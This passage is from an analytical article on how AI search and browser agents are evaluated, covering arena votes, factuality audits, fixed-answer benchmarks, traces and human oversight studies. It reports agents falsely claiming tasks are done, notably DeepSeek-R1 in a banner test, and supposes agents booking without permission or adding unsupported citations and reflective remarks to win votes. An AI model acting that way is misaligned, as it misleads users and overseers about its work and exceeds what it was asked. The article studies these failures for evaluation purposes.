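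Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the factuality weight rose. This would happen even if voters did not reward false claims, because models at the top of one ranking usually place lower on any other measure that is only loosely related to it. The positive correlation is, if anything, a small sign that voters favor the more accurate models.

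The differences between companies are more informative. Arena reports similar patterns in Text Arena and Search Arena.

| Company | Score as factuality counts for more | Factuality over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rises or stays level | Steady improvement |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Rises or stays level | Worse with Grok 4.1, then better from Grok 4.20 on |
| Anthropic | Falls or stays level | Little change over the past year |
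| Google | Falls or stays level | Little change, with the Gemini 2.5 models still its most factual |
| Meta | Falls sharply for muse-spark-1.1 | Large improvement, but still behind the leading labs |

A falling score means only that a model ranks lower on factuality than on preference; the model may still be accurate. Arena also compared factuality directly and found that OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual, although voters generally preferred Anthropic's. The score of Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell as sharply as that of Meta's model. Most open-source models' scores also fell, but those of mistral-medium-3.5 and a Tencent model did not.

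These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so they are a poor guide to which company is ahead now. The finding that user preference can rise without a steady improvement in factuality will probably hold for longer. Voters increasingly preferred newer models from nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models also improved steadily on factuality.

Accuracy also varied somewhat by subject. Models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions, where a user may have few ways to notice a mistake.

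### How far to trust the audit

When most claims are true, false alarms make up a larger share of the claims that an automated judge flags as false. Suppose that 7 of 100 claims are false, and that a judge catches 6 of them but also rejects 5 of the 93 true ones. It will flag 11 claims as false, close to Arena's figure for search, but 5 of those 11 will be true. These numbers are invented, but false alarms on that scale do occur.

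*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of factuality tests from Google, reports how accurately a judge detected contradictions in answers to questions about images. The judge found 78 percent of the contradictions that human annotators had marked, but the annotators agreed with only 63 percent of those it reported. Arena's search agents perform a different task and may be more accurate.

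Calibration corrects for much of this. If the probabilities are right on average, false alarms and missed errors cancel out over thousands of claims. This works as long as the new claims resemble those Arena used for calibration. If the search agents are worse at checking Russian sources or yesterday's news, the results will be inaccurate for models that receive more of those questions or answer them in more detail.

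Errors that favor one company are harder to average out. Language models used as judges tend to rate their own answers above others, as Arena reported in September, and a verifier related to one of the competitors could make the same mistakes as that competitor. Using several verifiers, as Arena does, reduces this risk only if they make different mistakes.

The audit also depends on the web, because Arena counts a claim as true if credible online sources confirm it. The models being tested read the same web, so a widespread error can appear in an answer and still pass the audit. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

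If a false story has not yet been corrected, a search agent may find only that story, and the audit could then mark an answer that repeats it as true. The audit could also mark a correct answer as false if the facts have since changed. For example, a laptop price that was right when the model answered may be wrong by the time the agents check it.

### What an average leaves out

Arena gives every claim in an answer equal weight. In a list of ten facts about a medicine, a wrong dose lowers the average as much as a wrong launch year, although only the dose could hurt someone. Arena calls its checks "very pedantic" and warns that they may not match what is most useful to people. For example, most people would want a detailed answer that is 90 percent true over a thin one that is entirely true, but the thin one scores higher on factuality.

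One alternative is to decide in advance which facts an answer needs. Cheng and colleagues had people write a rubric for each of their image questions, separating essential facts from optional ones. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the rubric, the image or common knowledge.

| Model | No contradictions | Covers the essential facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
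| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.1% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4 | 32.0% | 57.8% | 25.7% |

GPT-5 is ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro if only contradictions count. If answers must also be complete, Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. Arena's audit is closer to the first measure because it doesn't count omissions. This may explain some of the lead OpenAI's models have over Google's on Arena's factuality measure, though FACTS tested older models on questions about images.

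A person has to write a rubric for each question, which is practical for 1,500 test questions but not for every prompt that visitors type into Arena. Rubrics also work poorly for questions that ask for recommendations. Two laptop experts may disagree about which facts are essential, and the answer depends on what the user wants the laptop for.

### True claims with the wrong citation

A claim can be true even if the page cited for it doesn't support it. In the earlier example, an answer cites a review for a laptop's 14-hour battery life. If the battery does last 14 hours but the review never mentions it, the claim is true but the citation doesn't support it. A citation can also support a false claim, as it would if the reviewer had reported 14 hours by mistake.

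The first claim passes Arena's factuality audit but fails an audit of citation support, and the second does the opposite. A reader who wants to check the answer needs both audits, because a true claim with a useless link is no easier to verify than a false one.

Published failure rates suggest that the first case is common. Seo and colleagues found that 30.6 percent of citations misrepresented their sources, while Arena judged 11 percent of claims in search answers false. If both rates applied to the same answers, with one citation per claim, at least about 20 in every 100 claims would be true but poorly cited. This is only a rough estimate because the two audits used different questions and models.

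Scores on the FACTS tests also show that accuracy and faithfulness to a source are separate skills. In one test, models must write long answers using only a supplied document, and a judge checks whether each answer stays within it. OpenAI's o3 passed 36.2 percent of the time, although it correctly answered 74.8 percent of the search questions in the same suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the document test, scoring 74.2 percent, than on search, where it scored 63.9 percent.

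Neither of Arena's search rankings directly rewards good citations. The factuality audit does not assess citations, and in the 2025 votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. A model that adds unrelated links to true claims could gain votes without losing points on factuality.

### Tests with fixed answers

FACTS Search avoids having to check open-ended answers by using 1,884 questions that each have one known answer. People wrote 328 of them, and software built the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. One question asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, and answering it takes at least two steps.

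Three people checked that each answer was correct, had no valid alternative and was unlikely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues then removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, and a Gemini model grades their answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The results are from December 2025.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Not attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
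|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 88.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 22.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |

Google created the questions, supplied the grader and makes the winning model. However, its researchers removed questions that a Gemini model had already answered correctly, so some of the filtering worked against Gemini.

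Which model in this table is most accurate depends on how one counts refusals. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 14 percentage points fewer correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro, but a slightly higher share of the answers it did give were correct. Someone who can easily look elsewhere when a model refuses may prefer Claude, while someone who needs an answer to every question would do better with Gemini.

Arena never penalizes silence, so its scoring is closest to the last column, where the Claude models come first. Yet Arena found that Claude models tended to lose points when factuality counted for more. The two results are compatible because Arena tested newer models on everyday questions, which models have less reason to decline, and measured the loss against the high ratings that voters give Claude models.

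Fixed answers make grading much more reliable but limit what a test can cover. FACTS Search's five-year rule excludes prices, scores and news, which Search Arena's users often ask about. Its results are therefore better evidence of whether a model can find and combine stable facts than of whether it gets current facts right. Search Arena's audit also covers current questions, but each verdict is less certain.

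### How much of the accuracy comes from the search engine

FACTS Search gives every model the same search engine, while systems in Search Arena can use different ones. A system may lose points in Search Arena because its search engine returned poor pages, and we can't distinguish poor search results from a mistake by the model using either the votes or the factuality audit.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models and services, launched an index in August that reverses the FACTS design by keeping the model fixed and changing only the search service. The index averages scores on three tests with fixed answers: 200 hard questions from BrowseComp, 600 factual questions from the private set AA-Omniscience, and 900 research questions from DeepSearchQA, whose answers are lists.

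DeepSearchQA gives credit for completeness as well as accuracy. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of listed items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the model listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has four correct items and a model lists only one of them, the answer has perfect precision but an F1 score of only 0.4. Arena's average of claim probabilities would count that short list as fully accurate.

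In the results of 27 November 2026, the model scored 33 out of 100 without search. Artificial Analysis found that search raised this to between 68 and 86, depending on the service.

| Test | Without search | Lowest with search | Highest with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 45 | 67 | 90 |
| BrowseComp, hard questions | 17 | 63 | 94 |
| AA-Omniscience | 38 | 65 | 74 |

The choice of search service changed scores by 31 points on BrowseComp but only 9 on the single-fact questions of AA-Omniscience. When a question takes many steps, a poor search service has more chances to mislead the model.

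OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, also varies how many searches a model may run. Its best BrowseComp result by 11 August was 89.0 percent, for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a budget of 25 turns.

These differences are larger than many gaps between models. On FACTS Search, where all models share one engine, the top model scored 21 points higher than GPT-5.1. A developer who picks a model from the search leaderboard and connects it to a different search service may therefore get answers that are noticeably more or less accurate than the ones people voted on.

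## Why a vote on an answer does not show what a model does in a browser

Votes, factuality audits and tests with fixed answers all judge the text that a model writes. Someone who wants a model to work inside a browser also needs to know what it does before it writes anything. Votes on answers can't show this, for reasons that follow from how a battle works:

1. Voters judge two answers to their prompt, along with the citations. They don't see the trace, which is the step-by-step record of queries, pages and other steps behind an answer.
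2. The trace can therefore influence a vote only by changing the answer.
3. Many different traces can end in the same answer.
4. Votes can't distinguish between traces that end in the same answer, no matter how many people vote.

Suppose someone asks for a refundable hotel room in Lisbon from 3 to 5 April. One model opens the hotel's page, checks those dates and reads the cancellation terms. Another finds last year's terms on a review site and treats them as current. Both recommend the same hotel at €128 a night with free cancellation, and both link to the hotel's page. The voter has no reason to prefer either answer, although only the first model checked the dates and the current terms.

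Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data-processing inequality. For a given prompt,

I(trace; vote) ≤ I(trace; answer)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. More votes give a more precise estimate of what people prefer, but they can't recover information that the answers left out. Waiting time may leak a little, since a long search usually takes longer, but it doesn't show what the model did with the time.

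To judge how well a model uses a browser, voters need a model that can act in one and a way to see what it did. In Search Arena, the models only read the web and voters see only the final message. If the site displayed the models' traces, voters could judge those, but the traces contain no clicking, typing, logging in, buying or deleting. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tried to meet both needs by having agents operate a browser and showing voters each agent's steps and an animation of its screen.

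### Different searches, equally good results

Agents can search in very different ways and still be right equally often. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five search agents 270 questions from three tests. Three of the agents used the harness (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) from Tongyi DeepResearch, one with that agent's own model, one with GPT-5 and one with Qwen3-32B.

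The search counts below are medians for the BrowseComp questions. A chain is a series of searches in which each builds on an earlier one.

| Agent | Correct answers, all three tests | Searches per question | Length of longest chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi harness with GPT-5 | 58.1% | 21 | 3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 57.4% | 67 | 16 |
| MiroThinker | 50.0% | 103 | 26 |
| WebSailor | 28.9% | 27 | 6 |
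| Tongyi harness with Qwen3-32B | 17.8% | 6 | 2 |

The top two agents are effectively tied, since each figure has a margin of error of about six points. But Tongyi DeepResearch ran three times as many searches with its own model as with GPT-5 in the same harness, and its chains were five times as long. The version with its own model also searched more on the other two tests. WebSailor searched about as often as the GPT-5 version but was right only half as often, so the number of searches is also a poor guide to accuracy.

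These differences matter to whoever pays for the searches or waits for the answer, and may also affect how reliable an agent is on other questions. An agent that answers from memory will be right as long as the facts haven't changed, but a hotel may change its cancellation terms at any time.

Sang and colleagues also scored how well each agent's searches supported its answer. A language model identified which search results the agent used in later searches and which it used in the answer. An answer scored higher if its supporting evidence had the structure the question required and covered the question's conditions, and lower if the support included unverified facts from the agent's training.

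The researchers then examined 100 runs in which this score and the correctness of the answer disagreed. In 32, the answer was right despite a low score. Some of these agents had repeated nearly identical searches, and a smaller group had relied on memory and been lucky. The other 68 had high scores but wrong answers. In one, the agent decided without evidence that a question was about the singer Bruno Mars, then kept collecting facts about him even though some contradicted the question.

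A good trace therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and even a reader with the whole record can misjudge the result. When Sang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the full records and asked it to predict which answers were correct, it was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for always predicting "wrong". Traces usefully supplement checks of the answer but can't replace them.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, call the problem with judging only final answers a "high-score illusion". They propose a score for the whole run:

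U = correct × E^a × C^b

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, E measures efficiency, C measures the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and a and b are weights. With invented values of 0.5 for both weights, a correct run with E and C both at 0.9 scores 0.9. If C falls to 0.1, the score falls to 0.3 even though the answer is still correct. Two answers that look the same to a voter could receive these two scores. But the formula gives every wrong answer zero, so it does not measure how close a failed run came to success.

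A bad result also doesn't show where the work went wrong. A vote against the Lisbon answer wouldn't show whether the model had chosen a poor query, misread a page or summarised a correct page badly. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) addresses this problem with *TELBench*, a test in which models look for the harmful errors in research records divided into short spans.

### Reading a website and operating it

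All the agents in these comparisons mainly search and read, but a browser agent can do much more. Browser Use, the open-source library behind the agents that Anupam and colleagues tested, gives a model 24 actions, and only a few of them have a counterpart in a search-augmented model.

| Operation | Search-augmented model | Browser agent | Effect on the website or account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a query | Yes | Yes | None |
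| Open a page and read it | Yes, often as text from a search module | Yes | Usually none |
| Scroll | No | Yes | Usually none |
| Switch tab or go back | No | Yes | Usually none, but going back can clear a form |
| Click | No | Yes | Depends on what the agent clicks |
| Fill in a field or choose from a menu | No | Yes | Often none until the agent submits the form |
| Submit a form | No | Yes | Can place an order, send a message or delete a file |
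| Finish | Writes the answer | Reports success or failure | None, but the user may rely on the report |

The library has no separate actions for logging in, buying or deleting. The agent does these things by typing and clicking, and the same kind of click can open a photo of a room or pay for the room. To judge a click, an evaluator needs to know what was on the page when the agent clicked and what the user had asked for.

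### Finding a hotel room and booking it

A search-augmented model looking for the Lisbon room may quote an out-of-date price, or list free cancellation that applies only to a more expensive rate. The user can still notice the mistake before paying, because the model has only made a recommendation.

Now suppose that the user asks a browser agent to book the room. The agent has to find the hotel, enter the dates, choose the refundable rate, fill in the guest's details and pay. It can make all the search model's mistakes and also some that require acting on the site:

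- It enters the wrong date. The agent types 03/04 for 3 April, but the site reads this as 4 March.
- It buys something the user didn't want, such as travel insurance that the site had already ticked, or a second room because it clicked the payment button twice.
- It falsely reports that it has finished. The card payment fails, but the agent tells the user that the room is booked.
- It acts without permission. The user asked only for a shortlist, but the agent books a room, or cancels an existing reservation to make way for the new one.

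In most of these cases, the model could end with the same message, "Your room in Lisbon is booked." A voter who saw only that message would probably prefer it to an honest report that the payment had failed. Such false reports do occur. Anupam and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 often marked tasks as complete without noticing that a pop-up was blocking part of the page.

A true message can also leave out something important. The agent may have booked the right room but saved the user's card details or signed the user up for a newsletter. To find such side effects, an evaluator has to check the session record, the user's account or both.

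### What Search Arena's records contain

Search Arena's published records contain more than its voters saw, but researchers disagree about how much of the process the records cover. Miroyan and colleagues say the dataset contains "full system traces". Anupam and colleagues object that it lacks the sequence of websites visited and the actions taken on each, which makes it hard to compare partial progress or give feedback on individual steps.

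Part of the disagreement is about what "trace" means. Miroyan and colleagues list queries, retrieved documents, answers and preferences as the traces that earlier benchmarks lack. Anupam and colleagues use the word for a log of everything an agent did, in order.

The paper says the data include model names, conversations, votes, reasoning traces and the addresses of retrieved pages, but it doesn't mention a log of the order in which a model opened pages. The data also appear to lack the text of the pages, since Miroyan and colleagues had to download cited pages again for their study of citation support. A page may have changed in the meantime, so researchers can't always recover what the model read.

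The addresses are also incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages cited in 13,929 answers from the first Search Arena release with the pages in the models' search logs for those answers.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the log, median | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited, median | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |

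Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI returned only some of the pages its models had used, so the close match between its logs and citations may not reflect careful attribution. About 7 percent of the citations in the GPT-4o answers weren't in the logs, and in limited tests, OpenAI's own search interface showed far more page visits. Arena could record only what the companies' APIs returned, so an empty log may mean that the model didn't search or that the company didn't disclose the search.

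A long log is also ambiguous, because a search module can return pages that the model does not use. Strauss and colleagues assume that the model read every page in a log and found it relevant.

Two analyses disagree even on how many sources the models cited. In Arena's analysis of the early votes, OpenAI's models cited the fewest. Strauss and colleagues found that Google's models cited the fewest, with no valid citations in 92 percent of their answers. They rebuilt the counts from the raw logs because they thought Arena's data didn't separate search results from citations clearly enough. They also removed numbered citations that led to no source, mostly from Gemini's answers. Neither count is necessarily wrong, since the two teams used different definitions, but the records evidently leave a good deal to interpretation.

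Miroyan and colleagues are right that they released much more than the votes, and the audit of uncited pages would have been impossible without the extra data. But "full" is too strong a word for logs that companies may have trimmed. Anupam and colleagues are right that nobody can replay a run step by step from these records. However, the actions they say are missing are absent because the competing models didn't click on anything or complete any forms. Better record-keeping would have added only the order of the searches and perhaps the text of the pages.

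### How much an answer reveals about the search

An answer gives some evidence of how the model produced it. A citation usually shows that a page was among the search results, and whether the model cites a hotel's own site or an old review suggests how carefully it selected its sources. Many search models now run dozens of queries in sequence, so a good answer to a hard question is evidence that the model can plan, follow up on clues and recover from failed searches, which a browser agent also needs to do.

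Good searches tend to produce correct answers. Sang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect runs by the same agent using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct run has a higher process score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The average over the five agents was between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on the test. So if voters reliably chose correct answers, they would usually favor better searches too.

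The same pattern appears across whole systems. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the AI company MiroMind, scores 13 systems that research a question and write a report. It separately scores the quality of the report, its factual accuracy and the research process. On the 70 text-only tasks, the rankings by process and by outcome (the average of report quality and accuracy) agree on 68 of the 78 pairs of systems and disagree on eight. The other two pairs involve ties, and Kendall's tau is 0.77.

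Readers can judge the quality of a report more easily than its accuracy, so report quality alone is probably closer to what votes measure. Ranking models by report quality agrees with the process ranking on only 59 pairs and disagrees on 17, which lowers tau to 0.54. Kimi K2.5, for example, wrote the second-best reports but tied for ninth place on process.

Even these figures may overstate the connection. Part of the process score measures how well the report matches the research, so some agreement between process and outcome is built in. Language models gave all the scores, and MiroMind's own system came first. A system might also get a lower process score just because its company discloses less of the system's work.

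*MiroEval* also measured how well each report's main conclusions could be traced to the recorded research, and the systems scored between 37 and 63 out of 100. They scored higher, between 60 and 87, on whether findings from the research appeared in the report. The reports thus included much of what the systems found, but also conclusions with little visible support in the research, so a reader who tried to reconstruct the research from the report would often be wrong.

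Published reasoning can fill some of these gaps for researchers, though Search Arena's voters didn't see it. It is weaker evidence than a log of actions. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing agents, relies on observable traces because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A model may write "I checked the cancellation terms" without having done so, while a log would show when it opened the hotel's page and what the page contained.

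Votes on answers are therefore indirect evidence of how well a system searches. The evidence is better for a system's average over many questions than for any single run, and it becomes weaker when voters prefer an answer for its length or its links. It covers only part of what a browser agent has to do:

P(correct booking) = P(finds the right room) × P(books it correctly, having found it)

Suppose one model finds the right room 90 percent of the time and, when it does, books it correctly 60 percent of the time. Another finds the right room 80 percent of the time and, when it does, books it correctly 90 percent of the time. The first model will probably do better in votes on search answers, but it completes only 54 percent of bookings correctly, against 72 percent for the second.

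## Head-to-head votes on agents that operate a browser or a computer

BrowserArena applies the pairwise vote to agents that act in a browser. Anupam and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop. A participant submits a task, and two models attempt it on the live web through the same harness, Browser Use. The participant then sees each agent's output, its steps and an animation of its screen, and votes for one run or a tie.

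Anupam and colleagues told participants to avoid tasks that a chatbot or a page of search results could handle, such as naming the members of the Beatles. Listing the top-ranked Belgian players on chess.com qualified because the agent has to open the site and find the right table. This rule separates BrowserArena's tasks from most Search Arena prompts, but the published examples are still all requests for information, such as CNN's headlines, bus fares from Boston to New York or the last train from Cardiff to Barry Docks. An agent may have to click and type to find the last train, but it doesn't buy a ticket or change an account. BrowserArena therefore tests how well agents navigate websites to find information, and offers little evidence about mistakes such as booking the wrong hotel room.

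These votes are slow to collect. Ninety-eight paid participants supplied 109 usable tasks, and the median response in the largest batch took 35 minutes. The five models, all from 2025, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

### What 109 battles can settle

The five models averaged about 44 battles each. The earlier rule of thumb for near-even contests, 680 / √n, gives each rating a margin of error of about 100 points. BrowserArena could therefore easily miss a true gap of 100 points between two models, at which the stronger one would win 64 percent of their decisive battles. Even if all five models were equally good, the top-rated one would on average finish about 60 points above the mean by chance.

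*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) gives an invented example with five agents and 211 votes, nearly twice as many votes as BrowserArena has. The agents' intervals are still ±61 to ±68 points, and each overlaps its neighbor's. BrowserArena's votes could separate a very good agent from a very bad one, but they can't rank models of similar strength.

To test whether other people would have voted differently on the same runs, Anupam and colleagues asked new annotators to judge 25 of the tasks. The new annotators' majority vote matched the original vote 63.2 percent of the time, and every time once the researchers removed ties. People apparently disagreed about whether either run was better, rather than about which one.

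The perfect score is encouraging, but it comes from very few tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 25 gives 63.2 percent, but 12 out of 19 does, which suggests that some tasks were dropped, perhaps for lack of a majority. In that case, at most 12 agreements remained after ties were removed, and 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 78 percent.

### Failures that the step-by-step feedback exposed

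To find out where runs went wrong, Anupam and colleagues also collected feedback on individual steps. They got 218 annotated examples, which matches two runs for each of the 109 tasks. Software then grouped similar comments, and a language model described each group. A second tool produced much the same groups.

Repeated trouble extracting content from pages appeared in 54 of the 218 examples, and failures to handle cookie notices appeared in 12. These counts are rough because the groups overlap and change with the number of groups requested. Some groups, such as "Concise task structure", describe the task rather than a failure. The researchers picked three problems for closer study: pop-up banners, the choice between opening a web address directly and searching first, and websites that block automated visitors. When a site blocked them, the models differed in how many alternatives they tried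 before giving up.

An agent can save time by opening an address directly, but it may end up on a site that is harder to use than one a search would have found. Agents tried this in about a third of the annotated examples. To study the choice, Anupam and colleagues gave each model 100 trivia questions and recorded its first move. The agent searched Google in 428 of the 500 runs, went straight to Wikipedia in one, and answered from memory in nine. The other 62 runs failed.

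The follow-up test thus produced little of the direct navigation it was meant to examine. Its trivia questions didn't name a website, whereas participants often did, for example by asking for a train "on trainline". The test shows that these models usually search when they have no particular site to visit, but not whether going directly to a site makes them fail more often.

### DeepSeek-R1's first place

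The banner test gave a clearer result. Anupam and colleagues ran 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably displayed a privacy notice, and used o4-mini to examine the traces. The table shows their percentages converted into numbers of tasks.

| Model | Detected the banner | Closed the banner | Marked the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
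| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 4 | 79 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |

DeepSeek-R1 came first in BrowserArena's votes. It processes only text, so it could not see the screen. It never detected the banner, yet it reported success more than twice as often as any other model.

Anupam and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 consistently misleads users about banners. Their test doesn't fully support this, because o4-mini recorded only whether an agent reported that it had finished, not whether its answer was right. A privacy banner often covers part of the screen while the text behind it remains in the page's code, where a text-only agent can read it, so some of the 43 reports of success may have been true. The voters also judged other tasks, so the table doesn't prove that they rewarded false reports.

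Comparing the votes with tests of task completion gives a better reason to doubt the first-place ranking. The *Browser-Use* page of HAL, an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, reports results for three of the five models, all run with the same harness. One of the tests, *Online Mind2Web*, uses live versions of 136 popular websites. The ranges cover different reasoning settings.

| Model | Online Mind2Web | AssistantBench |
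|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38–39% | 13–17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 9% |
| o4-mini | 18–20% | 24–28% |

DeepSeek-R1 completed fewer tasks than Claude on both tests and far fewer than o4-mini on AssistantBench. BrowserArena's participants may have submitted tasks that suited it better, or it may have been lucky in its 44 or so battles. It may also have won votes by presenting finished work where its opponents reported being stuck. A voter who saw a neat list of headlines beside a report of failure would have had to study the animation closely to find a reason to prefer the second run.

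The votes don't show which of these explanations is right. The third is plausible, though, because in other experiments people often missed errors in an agent's work even when they could see its trace.

### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review a computer-use agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, the agent displayed its plan, its actions and screenshots. When participants had it compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets for a family, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed a log entry listing three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

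The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. It helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right.

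Twelve people per study is a small sample, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a controlled experiment with 36 participants. They had an agent do programming tasks, and some of its results had defects that caused no visible failure. Many participants missed these defects but felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

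In these studies people judged one agent at a time. In a battle, the voter can compare two runs. If the agents report different fares, at least one is wrong, which gives the voter a reason to look at the traces. The voter gets no such warning when both agents make the same mistake, or when one makes a mistake along the way but its result looks the same as the other's.

### Computer Agent Arena

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports the largest published set of votes on agents' actions. Its agents operate a whole desktop, including the browser, office programs, image editors and files. A user picks Windows or Ubuntu and either accepts one of more than 600 prepared starting points or sets one up by uploading files and opening websites. Two anonymous agents then carry out the same instruction at the same time on identical virtual machines in the cloud. At each step, an agent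 receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as clicking, typing or asking the user a question.

Afterwards, the user watches both recordings side by side. They choose which agent did better, or mark a tie or two bad runs, and label each result correct, partially correct or wrong. They can also rate individual steps and report safety problems. An ordinary battle doesn't collect these extra labels, which make it possible to measure success separately from wins.

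Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after filtering, from 1,058 users and on 12 agents. The table shows eight of them.

| Agent | Rating | Battles | Correct, according to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| OpenAI Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
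| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 266 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

The votes clearly separate the top of this table from the bottom, but the order at the very top is less certain. Wang and colleagues state that the intervals of the two Claude models don't overlap. However, 400 to 500 battles per model should give intervals of roughly ±25 to ±33 points, which would overlap because the models are only 27 points apart. Users also judged the second-placed model correct slightly more often than the first.

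About 42 percent of the tasks were requests for information, and 31 percent were requests for content such as documents or slides. The researchers removed tasks that needed an online account, a payment or a change to the system. Their data therefore include agents that edit and save files, but again none that make payments.

### Why the ranking differs from fixed benchmarks

Some agents ranked differently in the votes than on benchmarks with fixed tasks and automatic checks. UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two web benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, but below it in the votes. CoAct-1, an agent that can write and run code as well as click, completed 60.1 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark. That was a record at the time, but the agent came fifth in Computer Agent Arena.

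Wang and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to the tasks. They used a language model to compare 1,000 user tasks with those in OSWorld, and it classified only 207 as similar. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on these than on the rest, as expected for an agent tuned to tasks like OSWorld's. But the comparison covers seven agents, so each would have appeared in about 60 of the 207 battles, which gives a margin of error of nearly 90 points. The mismatch between the two sets of tasks is therefore well supported, but its effect on the ranking is less certain.

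CoAct-1's low rank also reflects what voters could see. It did well on technical tasks such as debugging but often chose the wrong tool for everyday ones, and its code could fail without any sign in the screen recording. Because a recording omits what an agent does in the background, voters may mark down an agent whose failure they can't understand, or fail to notice that an agent's code has changed the wrong file.

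### What voters rewarded

Agents had higher win rates when users judged more of their runs correct, and Wang and colleagues conclude that correctness is the main driver of preference. That is plausible, but the same person cast the vote and judged correctness on the same form. Users who liked a run may have judged its result more generously, which would inflate the correlation.

As a check, three annotators independently labeled 100 runs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness. Users therefore weren't voting at random. But the annotators relied on the same recordings, so they could all have missed the same hidden error.

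When both results were correct, voters showed no consistent preference for the run with fewer steps or less waiting. They favored agents that asked the user one or two questions over those that asked none or many, possibly because the instructions were short, averaging 17 words, and often vague.

In one battle, a user asked two agents to set a password on a PDF and verify it by reopening the file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set the password, closed the document and reopened it. UI-TARS-1.5 kept typing into an input box that wasn't active. The recordings gave the voter good reason to prefer Claude.

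Other preferences are harder to interpret. Agents won more often when their written reasoning contained words such as "retry" or "mistake", and less often when they repeated the same action. Users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request and tried to correct itself. Recovering from errors is valuable, and the reflective agents were also correct more often. But an agent could learn to write thoughtful remarks without working more carefully, just as a search model can add citations that don't support its claims. The correlations can't show whether voters would notice the difference.

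Reading the runs also revealed errors that a ranking doesn't show. Agents forgot intermediate results in long tasks, guessed at missing details when they should have asked, and made small slips such as adding text to a field without deleting the old text first. Newer agents probably make fewer of these mistakes. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0 percent in August 2026, up from CoAct-1's earlier record of 60.1 percent. The remaining errors may be less obvious, which would make voting harder.

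### The price of more votes

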